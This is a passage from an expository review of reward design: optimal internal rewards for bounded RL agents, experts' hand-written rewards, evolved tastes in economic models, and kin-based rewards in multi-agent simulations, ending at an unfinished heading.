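These agents had different handicaps, such as a short life or a poor memory. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that such handicaps are why a different reward can help. They call an agent bounded if it is limited in how far it can plan, what it can represent or how well it can learn. They define six agents to separate the effect of the reward from that of the limits.

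| | Usual settings | Best settings within the limits | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | A | B | C |
| Best available reward | D | E | F |

The designer's own reward here is the fitness-based reward. Each agent comes from an optimisation with at least as much freedom as the one to its left or above it, so performance can't fall from left to right or top to bottom. The paper's main claim is that E does strictly better than B in many environments. The paper also conjectures that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a separate reward, so C would do as well as F. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels had argued something similar about natural selection.

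B and E are usually impossible to find because there are too many settings to search. The experiments compare A with D instead, so the designer might be able to close part of the gap by keeping the original reward and choosing better settings.

The clearest test varied how far ahead the agent could plan. It used the same three corridors, but now the agent could see the worm. An agent with a planning depth of 3 considers what can happen in the next three steps. If the worm is further away, all its options look equally good under the fitness-based reward, and it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward separately at each depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, so no reward made a difference. At depth 8 or more it could plan all the way to any worm, and no reward did better than the fitness-based one. At the depths in between, the best reward helped, in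 some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

Sorg and colleagues then hid the worm again and ran the same planner for 200,000 steps. With the fitness-based reward, the agent ate an average of 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in the whole run. When it acted at random, it ate 0.0060 per step. With the best reward, it ate 0.0745, or one worm about every 13 steps. An unbounded agent, which remembered the corridors it had checked since its last meal, ate 0.1153, or one about every nine steps. The best reward therefore brought the forgetful agent to 65 per cent of what was possible, and giving it a memory would have improved its performance further.

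Two further experiments tested agents with faulty models. In the first, a dark room lies on the short route to the food, and the agent can't tell the room's two squares apart. With the fitness-based reward, the agent keeps entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. In the second, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and the agent keeps trying to push through. The best rewards for both worlds included a large penalty for being in places where the model had recently made errors, and the agents learned to take the long way round.

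| World | Acting at random | Fitness-based reward | Best reward found | Approximate optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The last experiment used a standard test problem in which the agent has to swing the tip of a two-jointed arm upward. The agent represented the arm's position and speed only coarsely. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip made it learn faster at every level of detail except the coarsest, and often helped more than making the representation finer.

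Potential-based shaping can compensate for some of these limits but not all. Sorg, Singh and Lewis prove this in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* by comparing two routes of equal length with the same start and end. Shaping adds the same total to both routes, whatever the potential, so it can't make a planner prefer one of them, whereas an unrestricted reward can.

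The extra freedom of unrestricted rewards doesn't help a planner whose only fault is that it stops looking after a few steps, because shaping with the true value function as the potential corrects that fault completely. In the experiment on planning depth, a perfect potential would therefore have worked at least as well as the bonus for neglected actions, though a designer can rarely build one. Planners for large problems usually also examine only a random sample of possible futures, which causes errors all along each route, not just at the end. In the experiments on such planners, unrestricted rewards could do better than even the best potential.

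### How much of the gain is exploration?

In the experiments with the hidden worm, all of the gain came from an exploration bonus, since the search had nothing else to add. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the bonus. The planner always takes the action that its model rates highest, so with the fitness-based reward it has almost no way to correct a wrong belief. Acting at random recovers about 15 per cent of the difference between 1.09 and 408.7 worms. None of the three agents combined the fitness-based reward with occasional random moves, which many learners make routinely, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 85 per cent ordinary exploration would have recovered.

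Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes are stronger evidence that a different reward can do more than encourage exploration. The learner in both made random moves at a rate chosen to suit each reward, and the best fitness-based reward already encouraged it to try new actions. The thirst penalty and the reward for opening boxes raised fitness above what that reward achieved. In the dark room and the world with the fan, the most heavily weighted part of the reward was a penalty that kept the agent away from places it predicted badly, whereas a curiosity bonus for unpredictable places would have drawn it towards them.

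Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, compared a reward found by search with a novelty bonus. The agents were neural networks that had to find keys, open doors and pick up objects in small grid worlds. Each candidate reward combined the reward for finishing the task with bonuses for four other events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box. Twelve numbers set the size of each event's bonus and how soon the agent could receive it again. Metoyer fixed the tests publicly before running the search and scored each reward by the agents' average success rate over training.

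| Task | Task reward only | With novelty bonus | With searched reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (used in the search) | 0.286 | 0.603 | 0.837 |
| UnlockPickup (used in the search) | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.349 |
| KeyCorridor (new) | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.457 |

On DoorKey, the novelty bonus alone produced more than half of the improvement, but on UnlockPickup it produced almost none. So rewarding the right kinds of event helped in ways that this novelty bonus did not. The comparison isn't quite even, because the search had adjusted all twelve numbers in the event reward, while the final evaluation used a novelty bonus of one fixed size.

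### Food in place of offspring

The agents in Singh's and Sorg's experiments did not reproduce. Singh and colleagues call the food eaten "a surrogate for what in biology would be reproductive success", and say that they could equally have used a procreation event. If eating represents giving birth, then opening a box or drinking represents an earlier step, such as finding food or safety. On this reading, the experiments support rewarding the steps that come before the event that counts towards fitness. They can't show that rewarding agents for food leads to more births than rewarding them for births.

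The substitution also makes the problem easier in one respect. The forager with the best reward ate about once every 25 steps, and none of the agents could die, whereas births are rarer and an animal can die before its first. Rarer births would make the fitness-based reward harder to learn from, so another reward could improve fitness more than it did in these experiments. But that reward would also be harder to find. If lifetime births varied as much as they do among animals, each candidate reward would need to be tested over about 500 lives, so testing 54,000 candidates would take 27 million lives.

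### What the search costs

Even when agents ate often, the searches took a lot of computation. In the Boxes experiment with constant food, Singh and colleagues averaged results over 200 environments. Testing 54,000 rewards with lives of 10,000 steps therefore took 108 billion steps for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. They say they weren't trying to search efficiently. Metoyer's search needed 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each, or roughly three billion steps, to choose among 240 candidates.

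The search for a reward is easier to justify if many agents will use the result. A species spreads its search over many generations, and a designer who plans to run thousands of similar agents can spread the work over all of them. Someone who needs only one agent might do better to train it for longer with the fitness-based reward, if it lives long enough.

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes a method that needs less computation and adjusts the reward during the agent's life. After each step, it changes the reward slightly in the direction that should increase the designer's score. The extra computation is proportional to what the agent already needs for planning. In several environments, agents that used this method did better than agents given the designer's reward. But the method learns from the designer's score, so it too would learn nothing from a forager that never breeds.

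Noise is a second problem. Metoyer compared an evolutionary algorithm, which concentrated on the neighbourhood of its best candidates, with a random search given the same budget. The top three candidates from the evolutionary search first scored between 0.68 and 0.71, but their scores fell by 0.10 to 0.18 when Metoyer retested them with fresh random seeds. Scores often fall like this when someone picks the best of many noisy estimates, but that doesn't explain why the top candidates from the random search rose slightly on retesting. On the two tasks used in the search, the winners of the two methods did not differ significantly in the final tests. Metoyer suggests that only a few choices mattered, such as giving pickups a positive reward, so 120 random draws were enough to get them right.

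A reward written by hand from knowledge of the task can also work better than one found by search. On the new task, KeyCorridor, agents with the searched reward reached a success rate of at least 90 per cent by the end of training in 4 of 20 runs. Metoyer also tried a handwritten reward, which rewarded agents for exploring, picking up the key and opening the locked door, but not for handling other objects or doors. With that reward, agents reached at least 90 per cent in all 20 runs.

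The guarantee that r* does at least as well as the fitness-based reward covers only the environments used in the search. Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey after adding one action that collected all the bonus then available without making any progress on the task. Their average success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.14, compared with 0.29 for agents that had only the task reward. The search couldn't have rejected a reward for this weakness, because the action didn't exist during the search.

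### A reward fitted to one learner

Because r* depends on the learner, a reward that works well for one learner may work badly for another. Booth, Knox and colleagues measured this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes. They tested 5,196 reward functions, again with one value for each combination of hunger and thirst, and ranked them by the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. They then changed the learner and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

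Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a τ of 0.07. The other changes to the discount factor, and a change to the learning rate, gave values between 0.04 and 0.12. How well a reward worked for one learner therefore barely predicted how well it would work for another. With one reward, the agent spent between 5,000 and 20,000 of 400,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 when it was 0.8.

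Most of the 5,196 rewards were never serious candidates, so the correlation across all of them could be low even if the same few rewards were best for different learners. Booth and colleagues checked for this by comparing each learner's best reward with the top three for another learner. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the learner did significantly better with its own best reward.

The researchers also compared four learning algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards. The highest τ for any pair of algorithms was 0.25, and most values were close to zero. For two of the four, the widely used neural-network methods PPO and A2C, the best reward was the plain fitness-based one, which gave 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues had found that a thirst penalty raised fitness for a different learner in the same small world, but these two did best without one.

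A reward may carry over more easily to a new world than to a new learner. Sorg and colleagues swapped the rewards they had found for the dark room and the world with the fan. The swap made no measurable difference in the dark room (0.0896 worms per step instead of 0.0895) and reduced the score only from 0.0806 to 0.0782 in the world with the fan. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 gave a single reward that worked well in both. But the two worlds had much in common, and the reward was correcting the same weakness in the same learner. On KeyCorridor, which differed more from the training tasks, the reward Metoyer had found by search still helped, but the agent solved the task in only a fifth of the runs.

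### When experts write the reward by hand

Most designers choose a reward by trial and error instead of running a search. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners said they had arrived at their latest reward function this way. To see how well this works, the researchers gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to produce the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and could win a $10 bonus if their agent was among the ten best.

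All the available algorithms could learn the task from the fitness-based reward, but 97 per cent of the participants added rewards for something else. In 53 per cent of cases, the best behaviour under the final reward was not the best behaviour for the task in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant gave the agent a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the agent could get more reward by staying at the water than by going to the food.

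The best reward that Singh and colleagues found gave that state a value of −0.01, only slightly better than the −0.05 for being thirsty as well. Of the 30 experts, 83 per cent reasoned differently at some point, ranking the four states from worst to best and giving each a number to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time, so that small rewards at every step can outweigh a large one that takes many steps to reach.

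The test that 53 per cent failed is stricter than the one in the definition of r*. Booth and colleagues asked whether the behaviour that earns the most reward was the right one, while Singh and colleagues ask only how much fitness a particular learner achieves. A reward that is maximised by the wrong behaviour can pass the second test, as the food reward did for the forager that lived 10,000 steps. But it can pass only while the learner falls short of maximising the reward. With a better algorithm or a longer life, the agent may learn to go to the water and stay there.

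The experts also tended to discard rewards that would have worked well under other settings. Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one was correct in at least the easy layouts, and retested all their rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward did much better than the final one with at least one algorithm. In one case, the discarded reward scored 138,092 and its replacement scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. Not all of these choices were necessarily mistakes, since the final reward may have been the right one for the participant's own settings.

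Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define two rewards. One should state the task and be used only to score the results. The other should be treated as a setting of the learner, which the designer tunes along with the discount factor and retunes whenever the algorithm changes.

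## Why did natural selection make food and sex rewarding, and not only offspring?

People enjoy eating and sex for their own sake, and many who enjoy both don't want children. Humans therefore seem to have evolved progress rewards, even though only descendants count for natural selection and a birth reward would have matched fitness exactly. Economists are particularly interested in why, because they usually assume that a person acts to maximize the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. A utility for offspring alone corresponds to a birth reward, and a utility for eating corresponds to a progress reward.

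Their answer borrows a standard problem from economics, in which a firm's owner sets a manager's pay and the manager then decides how to run the firm. Each has information that the other lacks. Natural selection takes the place of the owner by setting the utility function, and the individual, like the manager, chooses what to do. Selection doesn't plan or know anything, but after many generations it may leave a population with roughly the utility function that a designer interested only in fitness would have chosen.

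### Too few births to learn from

A person who cared only about offspring could try different ways of life and see which produced more of them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, show how unreliable this would be with an example in which option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3, option B produces two with probability 1/3, and each otherwise produces one. An individual who tries each option once, adopts the one that gave more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie will choose the worse option one time in three.

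To reduce that error to about 5 per cent, an individual would have to try each option about eleven times, and few live long enough to do that. An individual that inherits a preference for A makes no such mistakes, because selection among its ancestors has in effect already compared the options.

As with the forager, this difficulty disappears for someone who already understands how food leads to survival and children.

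### A model of a risky meal

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask how good that understanding has to be. In their model, a person decides whether to accept an option, such as a meal that is risky to obtain. The person succeeds if they survive long enough to reproduce, which happens with probability p if they eat and q if they skip the meal. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next.

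The person can't see p or q directly. They get a signal about each, such as the tracks of a predator or the signs of a drought, and turn each signal into an estimate. Success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0. Eating also brings a utility of y, whatever happens afterwards. The person therefore eats if

y + estimate of p > estimate of q

If y is 0, the person cares only about success. If y is positive, they also like eating for itself. Over the generations, selection favours the values of y that lead to the most success.

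The model's main restriction is that the person uses the same rule to interpret every signal. If tracks are a reliable sign of danger and dry weather is a poor sign of famine, a perfect reasoner would trust the tracks more than the weather, but this person can't. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can't easily remove this flaw. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, but building in knowledge of how vitamin A affects the body would require a far more complicated change to the brain. Nor could anyone learn those effects by trial and error in time to use them.

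They derive two results. If the person interprets the signals correctly, the best value of y is 0. Such a person already eats whenever the evidence favours it, so a taste for eating could only change decisions that were right. If the person misinterprets the signals, some other value of y almost always leads to more success. The exception is when the errors happen to cancel out in the cases where the person is undecided. In general, the best y satisfies

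E[p − q | estimate of p − estimate of q = −y] = 0

The left-hand side is the average true advantage of eating over the occasions when the person is undecided. If it is positive, a slightly stronger taste increases success by turning some of those occasions into meals, and if it is negative, a slightly weaker taste does better. This argument assumes that the true advantage of eating doesn't fall, on average, as the estimated advantage rises.

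### The risky meal in numbers

One of their examples makes the effect easy to calculate. Skipping the meal always has a 1/3 chance of success. The chance of success from eating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the person knows it exactly. But they know nothing about the danger of skipping, so their estimate of q is a random number between 0 and 1.

Without a taste for eating, the person is undecided when p equals the random estimate of q. In those cases p averages 1/2, while skipping succeeds 1/3 of the time, so eating would be the better choice on average. With a taste of y = 1/3, the person is undecided when p is 1/3 below the estimate. Then p lies between 0 and 2/3 and averages 1/3, which equals the success rate of skipping, so no other taste does better. The overall success rates are as follows.

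| | No taste for eating (y = 0) | Taste for eating (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who guesses the danger of skipping | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| Person who knows that skipping succeeds one time in three | 0.556 | 0.500 |

For the person who guesses, the taste prevents more mistakes than it causes. Over 1,000 occasions, they wrongly refuse 56 meals instead of 222, and wrongly accept 167 instead of 56.

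The taste harms a person who knows the true odds, because it makes them eat every time, even when the meal is very dangerous. Someone who has the taste and then learns the odds does worse than before, with a success rate of 0.500 instead of 0.525. The taste made up for missing knowledge, but it still pushes them to eat once they have that knowledge.

Potential-based shaping couldn't replace this taste, which helps only because it changes how this person ranks eating and skipping.

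### What determines the strength of a taste

In this model, the strength of a taste depends on the mistakes people would make without it, rather than on how much the thing they enjoy contributes to reproduction. Someone who enjoys sex and knows what leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship, however important courtship is. But the consequences of sex itself are harder to judge. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time. Selection could more easily adjust the strength of sexual desire than build in knowledge of that figure and how it varies with age and health.

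They explain some fears in a similar way. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp kills one time in 1,000 and otherwise gives no sign of danger, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills two times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the person very ill. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but a survivor learns to avoid it. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe can keep crossing it, and after 1,000 crossings has a 63 per cent chance of being dead. An inborn fear is therefore more useful for snakes, because people cannot learn of the danger from the crossings they survive.

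The same reasoning can also explain temptation. People may judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well but the value of eating a steak poorly, so the best taste for steak is weaker when they still have to hunt for it. In one of the paper's examples, the best extra utility for eating is 1/8 when the food is out of sight and 3/8 when it is in front of the person. If selection can't attach different tastes to the two situations, it can produce the same effect with a taste of 1/8 and a penalty of 1/4 for leaving visible food uneaten. The person then feels worse for having seen the steak and resisted it. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that this inner conflict could have been useful in the environment where it evolved, so it need not be a side effect of modern life.

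### Inherited facts and local facts

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) start from a person who reasons perfectly but doesn't know everything relevant. Much as Singh and colleagues do, they divide the facts that determine the best choice into stable ones, which selection can build into inherited tastes, and local ones, which only the individual can observe.

A person born knowing the stable facts could combine them with local observations and would need no utility for anything except offspring. Or a person could inherit the right response to every possible situation, but the list would be immense and would fail in any situation the person's ancestors had never met. Rayo and Robson consider a third possibility the most realistic, in which the utility function reflects the stable facts and the individual uses local knowledge to maximise it. Someone who likes food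 and knows where to find it will go there without knowing why food matters.

Their simplest example can be put in terms of sweet food. Suppose that fitness falls with the square of the distance between the amount a person eats and the ideal amount. Ancestral experience suggests an ideal of 16 portions a week, and the person's own evidence suggests 10. If the ancestral estimate has an error variance of 1 and the person's own has a variance of 3, the ancestral estimate is three times as precise, and the best combined estimate is

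¾ × 16 + ¼ × 10 = 14.5

A person who cared only about fitness would eat 10 portions, because they don't know about the ancestral estimate. But they will choose 14.5 if their utility for eating x portions is

fitness − 3(x − 16)²

The second term is a taste for amounts close to 16. Its weight of 3 is the precision of the inherited information divided by the precision of the person's own information. If the person had perfect information, the best weight would be 0. In a stable world, this taste reduces the average loss of fitness from 3 to 0.75.

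Rayo and Robson prove that a utility of this form, fitness plus a term for each action, leads to the best choice given all the available information, under these conditions:

- Higher values of either kind of information make higher values of the unknown state of the world more likely.
- Each action has diminishing returns for fitness.
- A higher state of the world makes more of every action worthwhile.
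- Doing more of one action never reduces the benefit of doing more of another.

The last condition rules out many real choices. For example, two foods that can replace each other violate it, because eating more of one makes the other less useful. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so a suitable utility function may still exist in such cases, but the proof doesn't provide one.

The two papers agree that someone with complete knowledge and perfect reasoning should care only about offspring. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, a person misinterprets evidence, and one fixed taste has to correct the errors in many situations, so some mistakes remain. Rayo and Robson assume a person who lacks some knowledge but interprets evidence perfectly. Selection can shape this person's taste for every amount of every action, which fully makes up for the missing knowledge. Rayo and Robson's result depends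 on much stronger assumptions, including that selection has found exactly the right function for these tastes.

### Sugar and contraception

Both models rely on the past being a good guide to the present, but for sugar it no longer is. For most of human history, sweet food was scarce and a good source of energy, so a strong taste for it probably did little harm. Many people can now buy as much as they like. If the ideal amount in the example falls to 10 portions, a person with the inherited taste still eats about 14.5. Their average loss of fitness is 20.4, compared with 3 for someone who relies only on their own evidence. The taste is still an advantage if the ideal has moved by less than about 2.2 portions.

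Better information doesn't solve this problem. Even a person who knows for certain that 10 is ideal will eat 14.5, because the taste has the same weight as before. This may be why people who understand nutrition still find it hard to eat less sugar.

When sex regularly led to children, a desire for sex could increase reproduction even in someone who had no wish for a child. Contraception lets people satisfy that desire without having children. Rayo and Robson list contraception among the changes that may have made the inherited mechanism a poor guide to fitness. They also cite the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that came with rising incomes, as evidence that people readily give up expected offspring for other things they value. A later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013), uses the model to help explain that transition.

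The usual reply is that such failures don't count against the theory, because selection changes inherited tastes only from one generation to the next. Rayo and Robson claim that their mechanism led to the best choices in hunter-gatherer societies, but accept that it may not do so now. In Robson and Robalino's example, individuals who inherit the right preference have about 7 per cent more offspring than those who experiment. If offspring always inherit their parent's type, a type with that advantage takes about 100 generations to grow from one in 1,000 of the population to half. That is roughly 2,500 years for humans, and the contraceptive pill has been on sale only since about 1960.

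People can sometimes correct for outdated tastes. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest treating an urge as evidence about what used to work and asking whether that evidence still applies. An urge to put on fat before winter deserves little weight where famine is unlikely. A pregnant woman's dislike of certain foods may deserve more weight, since some of them contain toxins that can reach the fetus.

### What the models leave out

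The reply about slow selection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. Almost any harmful taste can be explained by a change in the environment, unless there is independent evidence of what the earlier environment was like. Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* similarly objects that Robson's earlier work modelled the ancestral problem as a repeated choice between gambles with unknown odds, but gave no evidence that human ancestors ever faced such a problem. The criticism predates the two main papers, but it applies to them too. Neither estimates the strength of any real taste, so their numbers show only that the mechanism could work.

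Vromen also noted that Robson's account left out culture, which can change behaviour much faster than selection changes tastes. *The Cultural Evolution of Low Fertility* offers a cultural explanation for falling birth rates. In its experiment, women played an older woman advising a younger one about having children. Those assigned to advise a daughter were more likely to think that the choice favouring reproductive success was correct. The paper argues that this bias in advice could partly explain the demographic transition as societies modernise. If so, birth rates could fall without any mismatch between inherited tastes and the modern world, although culture and mismatch could both contribute.

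These models also simplify by assuming that people can feel utilities of any size and notice any difference between them. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) instead assumes that the brain can produce only a limited range of feelings and can't reliably tell similar ones apart. People then choose better if utility changes most steeply over the outcomes they are likely to face, and if that steep part moves when circumstances change. A person who gets a better home would soon judge later choices by a new standard. In the model, people do best if they don't foresee this adjustment, since foreseeing it would distort their earlier choices. They therefore expect more lasting satisfaction from a change than they get.

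The models also treat fitness as something a person could in principle aim at directly. Rayo and Robson count offspring adjusted for quality, but a parent may not live to see how well the children survive and reproduce. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* argues that fitness is unsuitable as a guide to decisions because it plays out over a longer time than the decision-maker's life. The number of surviving grandchildren is usually known too late for an organism to learn from it, so organisms need earlier signals, such as hunger and the pleasure of eating.

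## What happens when simulated agents are rewarded for reproduction itself?

An animal can't learn from grandchildren born after its death. In a simulation, the program can track which agents are alive at every step and which genes they carry, so it can keep counting an agent's descendants after the agent dies and add them to the agent's reward. A few researchers have used this information to reward reproduction, or the survival of genes, directly.

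### Rewarding every living copy of a gene

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) proposes a method called Evolution via Evolutionary Reward. The method is based on the view that selection acts on genes rather than on individual animals. An agent's offspring, siblings and cousins carry some of the same genes, so the agent can also spread its genes by helping them. Biologists measure this with inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own reproduction plus that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness.

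Each simulated agent has a list of N genes. The kinship between agents i and j is the share of positions at which their lists match:

k(i, j) = matching genes / N

Two clones have a kinship of 1, and two agents with no genes in common have a kinship of 0. At every step of its life, agent i receives

r(i) = Σ k(i, j), summed over all agents j alive at the next step

The sum includes the agent itself, so an agent with four living clones and two living relatives that each share half its genes gets 1 + 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 6.

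A child adds to this reward for as long as it lives, so an agent gains little by breeding quickly and abandoning its young. An agent also gets at least 1 for every step it survives, so the reward isn't sparse. A novice that learns to feed itself earns more even before it has offspring.

### Credit after death

At its last step, the agent receives a final reward equal to the discounted total of everything the sum would have paid from then on. If K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on are the kinship-weighted numbers of agents alive at successive steps, its return is

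G = K₁ + γK₂ + γ²K₃ + …

The formula is the same whether the agent dies after five steps or fifty, and its death only removes one agent from the count. The argument that maximising the reward maximises fitness rests on this. The best behaviour is the one that leads to the most copies of the agent's genes, with later copies discounted, whether or not the agent is still alive.

An old agent can even increase its return by dying. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an infertile agent has five steps to live. Staying alive adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.1 to its return. If a clone eats the agent and the food lets it have one more child, which lives for 40 steps, that child adds 9.85, discounted to the time of its birth. Dying therefore gives the higher return if the child is born within eight steps. A plain birth reward would give the old agent no reason to do anything, since it can't have more offspring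 itself.

To calculate the final reward exactly, the program would have to keep running the simulation after every death. In a world that can feed 100 agents, with γ = 0.9, it would need 88 more steps to get within 0.1 of the true value. Abrantes and colleagues estimate the reward instead. Each living agent has a neural network that predicts its future reward, and the dead agent's final reward is the average prediction for its living relatives, weighted by kinship. If it has no living relatives, the final reward is zero.

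### What the argument leaves out

Abrantes and colleagues say that their reward is always aligned with fitness but not guaranteed to be optimally aligned. It is a fitness-based reward in the sense used earlier, but a particular learner might leave more copies of its genes with a different reward.

The reward is also noisy. In a family of 100, a birth or death at the other end of the world changes an agent's reward by 1, even if the agent had no part in it. This doesn't change which action is best, but it makes the effect of any single action harder to detect. The method reduces the noise by averaging the whole family's forecasts during life as well as at death.

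A third problem is that a strategy can produce a high expected number of copies and still lead to almost certain extinction. Suppose a risky strategy triples a family in half of all generations and cuts it to a fifth in the other half. The average growth factor is 1.6, but one good and one bad generation together leave the family at 60 per cent of its starting size. Over many generations it almost certainly dies out. Abrantes and colleagues suggest, as future work, rewarding the logarithm of the growth factor instead. The risky strategy's reward would then average −0.26 per generation, compared with 0.10 for steady growth of 10 per cent.

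### Clones on a grid

They tested the method in two worlds. In the simpler one, five agents with different genomes start on a 50 by 50 grid. Each genome has a single gene and every child is a clone of its parent, so kinship is always 0 or 1. An agent eats one unit of food per step and dies when it runs out of food or reaches the age limit of 50 steps. At each step it can move one square and attack a neighbour. Two attacks kill an agent, and the killer gets half of the victim's food.

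An agent gives birth as soon as it is between 5 and 40 steps old, has stored more than 20 units of food, and has an empty square beside it. It passes 10 units to the child. It doesn't choose whether to breed, because its ten actions cover only moving and attacking.

The agents passed through four stages during training:

1. They learned to survive, and attacked every other agent they met.
2. They became good enough at finding food to reproduce. Their numbers rose quickly, so relatives met more often and killed each other more often.
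3. They learned to recognise relatives and spare them, and their average lifespan reached its highest point.
4. Old, infertile agents began to let younger relatives eat them. The population grew, although the average lifespan fell.

To check whether cannibalism helped in the fourth stage, the researchers blocked all attacks within one family. Across 90 test episodes, that family became smaller than it did when its members could eat each other. Before the fourth stage, blocking these attacks made the family larger.

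The researchers compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that randomly samples the weights of a neural network and shifts its sampling towards weights that score well. The score was at first the family's size summed over time, and later its size after 500 steps. Both methods used the same small network, with 23,616 weights, and each ran on 20 processors. The reward-trained agents had larger populations, longer lives and higher birth rates than the CMA-ES agents. When two families from each method shared a world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out.

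The CMA-ES agents had learned to sweep diagonally across the grid in a line. This gave the food time to regrow, but the strategy worked only without competitors. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that CMA-ES wasn't designed for settings where other agents are also learning. Both methods aimed at larger families, so the comparison is mostly between two ways of learning and doesn't show whether it's better to reward family size than food.

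### A food reward in the same world

Abrantes and colleagues did use a food reward as well, which they call the sugary reward:

food reward of i = Σ k(i, j) × food collected by j at this step

This is a progress reward, but unlike the forager's food reward, it includes what relatives collect. If the forager were also rewarded for the food its clones found, one child that foraged equally well would double its reward, which would give it a reason to breed.

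In this world, the food a family collects is also a good measure of its size. Each agent eats one unit per step, so in the long run a family must collect about one unit per member per step, plus what it wastes. The two rewards differ only because of waste. A family of 100 that loses 20 units per step, for example when members die with stored food, can earn as much food reward as a family of 120 that loses none.

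The food reward arrives sooner than a reward based on the number of living relatives. If a newborn with 10 units of food finds nothing more, it takes about ten steps to starve, and the number of living relatives falls only then, whereas the food reward reflects the failure to find food at once.

The researchers trained the larger of their two networks, with 244,288 weights, on both rewards. The same four stages appeared with each, but families rewarded for living relatives took longer to learn and progressed less steadily. Sometimes one family got far ahead, and the others disrupted the whole population when they caught up. This happened twice in one simulation, and the researchers named the episodes the First and Second Family Wars.

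This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, and agents learned faster with the progress reward without behaving visibly worse. But the paper plots the two training histories in separate graphs, and it doesn't report how many training runs each reward had or test whether the difference could be due to chance. The simulated world also favoured the food reward, because any agent of the right age bred automatically once it had gathered enough food.

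The second world used the smaller network and, to speed up training, only the food reward. Agents have 32 genes and need a partner to reproduce. Two fertile agents that stand next to each other have a child that gets half its genes from each. Finding a mate is risky, because at first no agents are related and neighbours often attack. The agents still became better at keeping the founders' genes alive, and seemed to gather in one part of the map once they were fertile. The food reward could lead to mating because it also counted relatives' food.

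### Three formulas for gene survival

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, propose three rewards based on the same measure of kinship. An agent i would receive one of these at each step:

- **Longevity reward:** Σ k(i, g), summed over the different genotypes g that are alive. A genotype is a complete list of genes, and it counts once however many agents carry it.
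- **Combined reward:** Σ k(i, j), summed over all living agents j. This is the reward that Abrantes and colleagues had used.
- **Replication reward:** the combined reward at this step minus the combined reward at the previous step. Each birth adds the newborn's kinship, and each death subtracts the dead agent's.

Suppose two agents of type A and one of type B are alive, and the types share half their genes. An A agent would receive the following.

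| What happens at this step | Longevity | Replication | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No births or deaths | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Another A is born | 1.5 | +1 | 3.5 |
| The other A dies | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| The only B dies | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

With the longevity reward, an agent gets no immediate reward for extra copies of A. The copies matter only because they make it less likely that A will disappear. Rosseau and colleagues expect agents to discover reproduction anyway, because a mortal agent's genes can't last without it.

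The replication reward looks most like a birth reward, but over an endless future it ranks behaviours in exactly the same order as the combined reward. If G is the discounted total of the combined reward and K₀ is the count at the start, the discounted total of the changes is

(K₁ − K₀) + γ(K₂ − K₁) + γ²(K₃ − K₂) + … = (1 − γ)G − K₀

Since γ and K₀ are fixed, whatever raises one total also raises the other. With γ = 0.99, a clone that lives for 40 steps adds 33.1 to the combined total. It adds 1 to the replication total at birth and subtracts 0.669 at death, for a net gain of 0.331, one hundredth of 33.1.

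This holds only if rewards still count towards the agent's total after it dies. Otherwise, the replication reward never subtracts anything for the deaths of children that outlive the agent, while the combined reward stops counting those children when the agent dies. The two rewards can also be very different to learn from. The replication reward is zero whenever the number of relatives stays the same, so it is sparse in a small family, while the agent receives the combined reward at every step.

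### Cooperation without births

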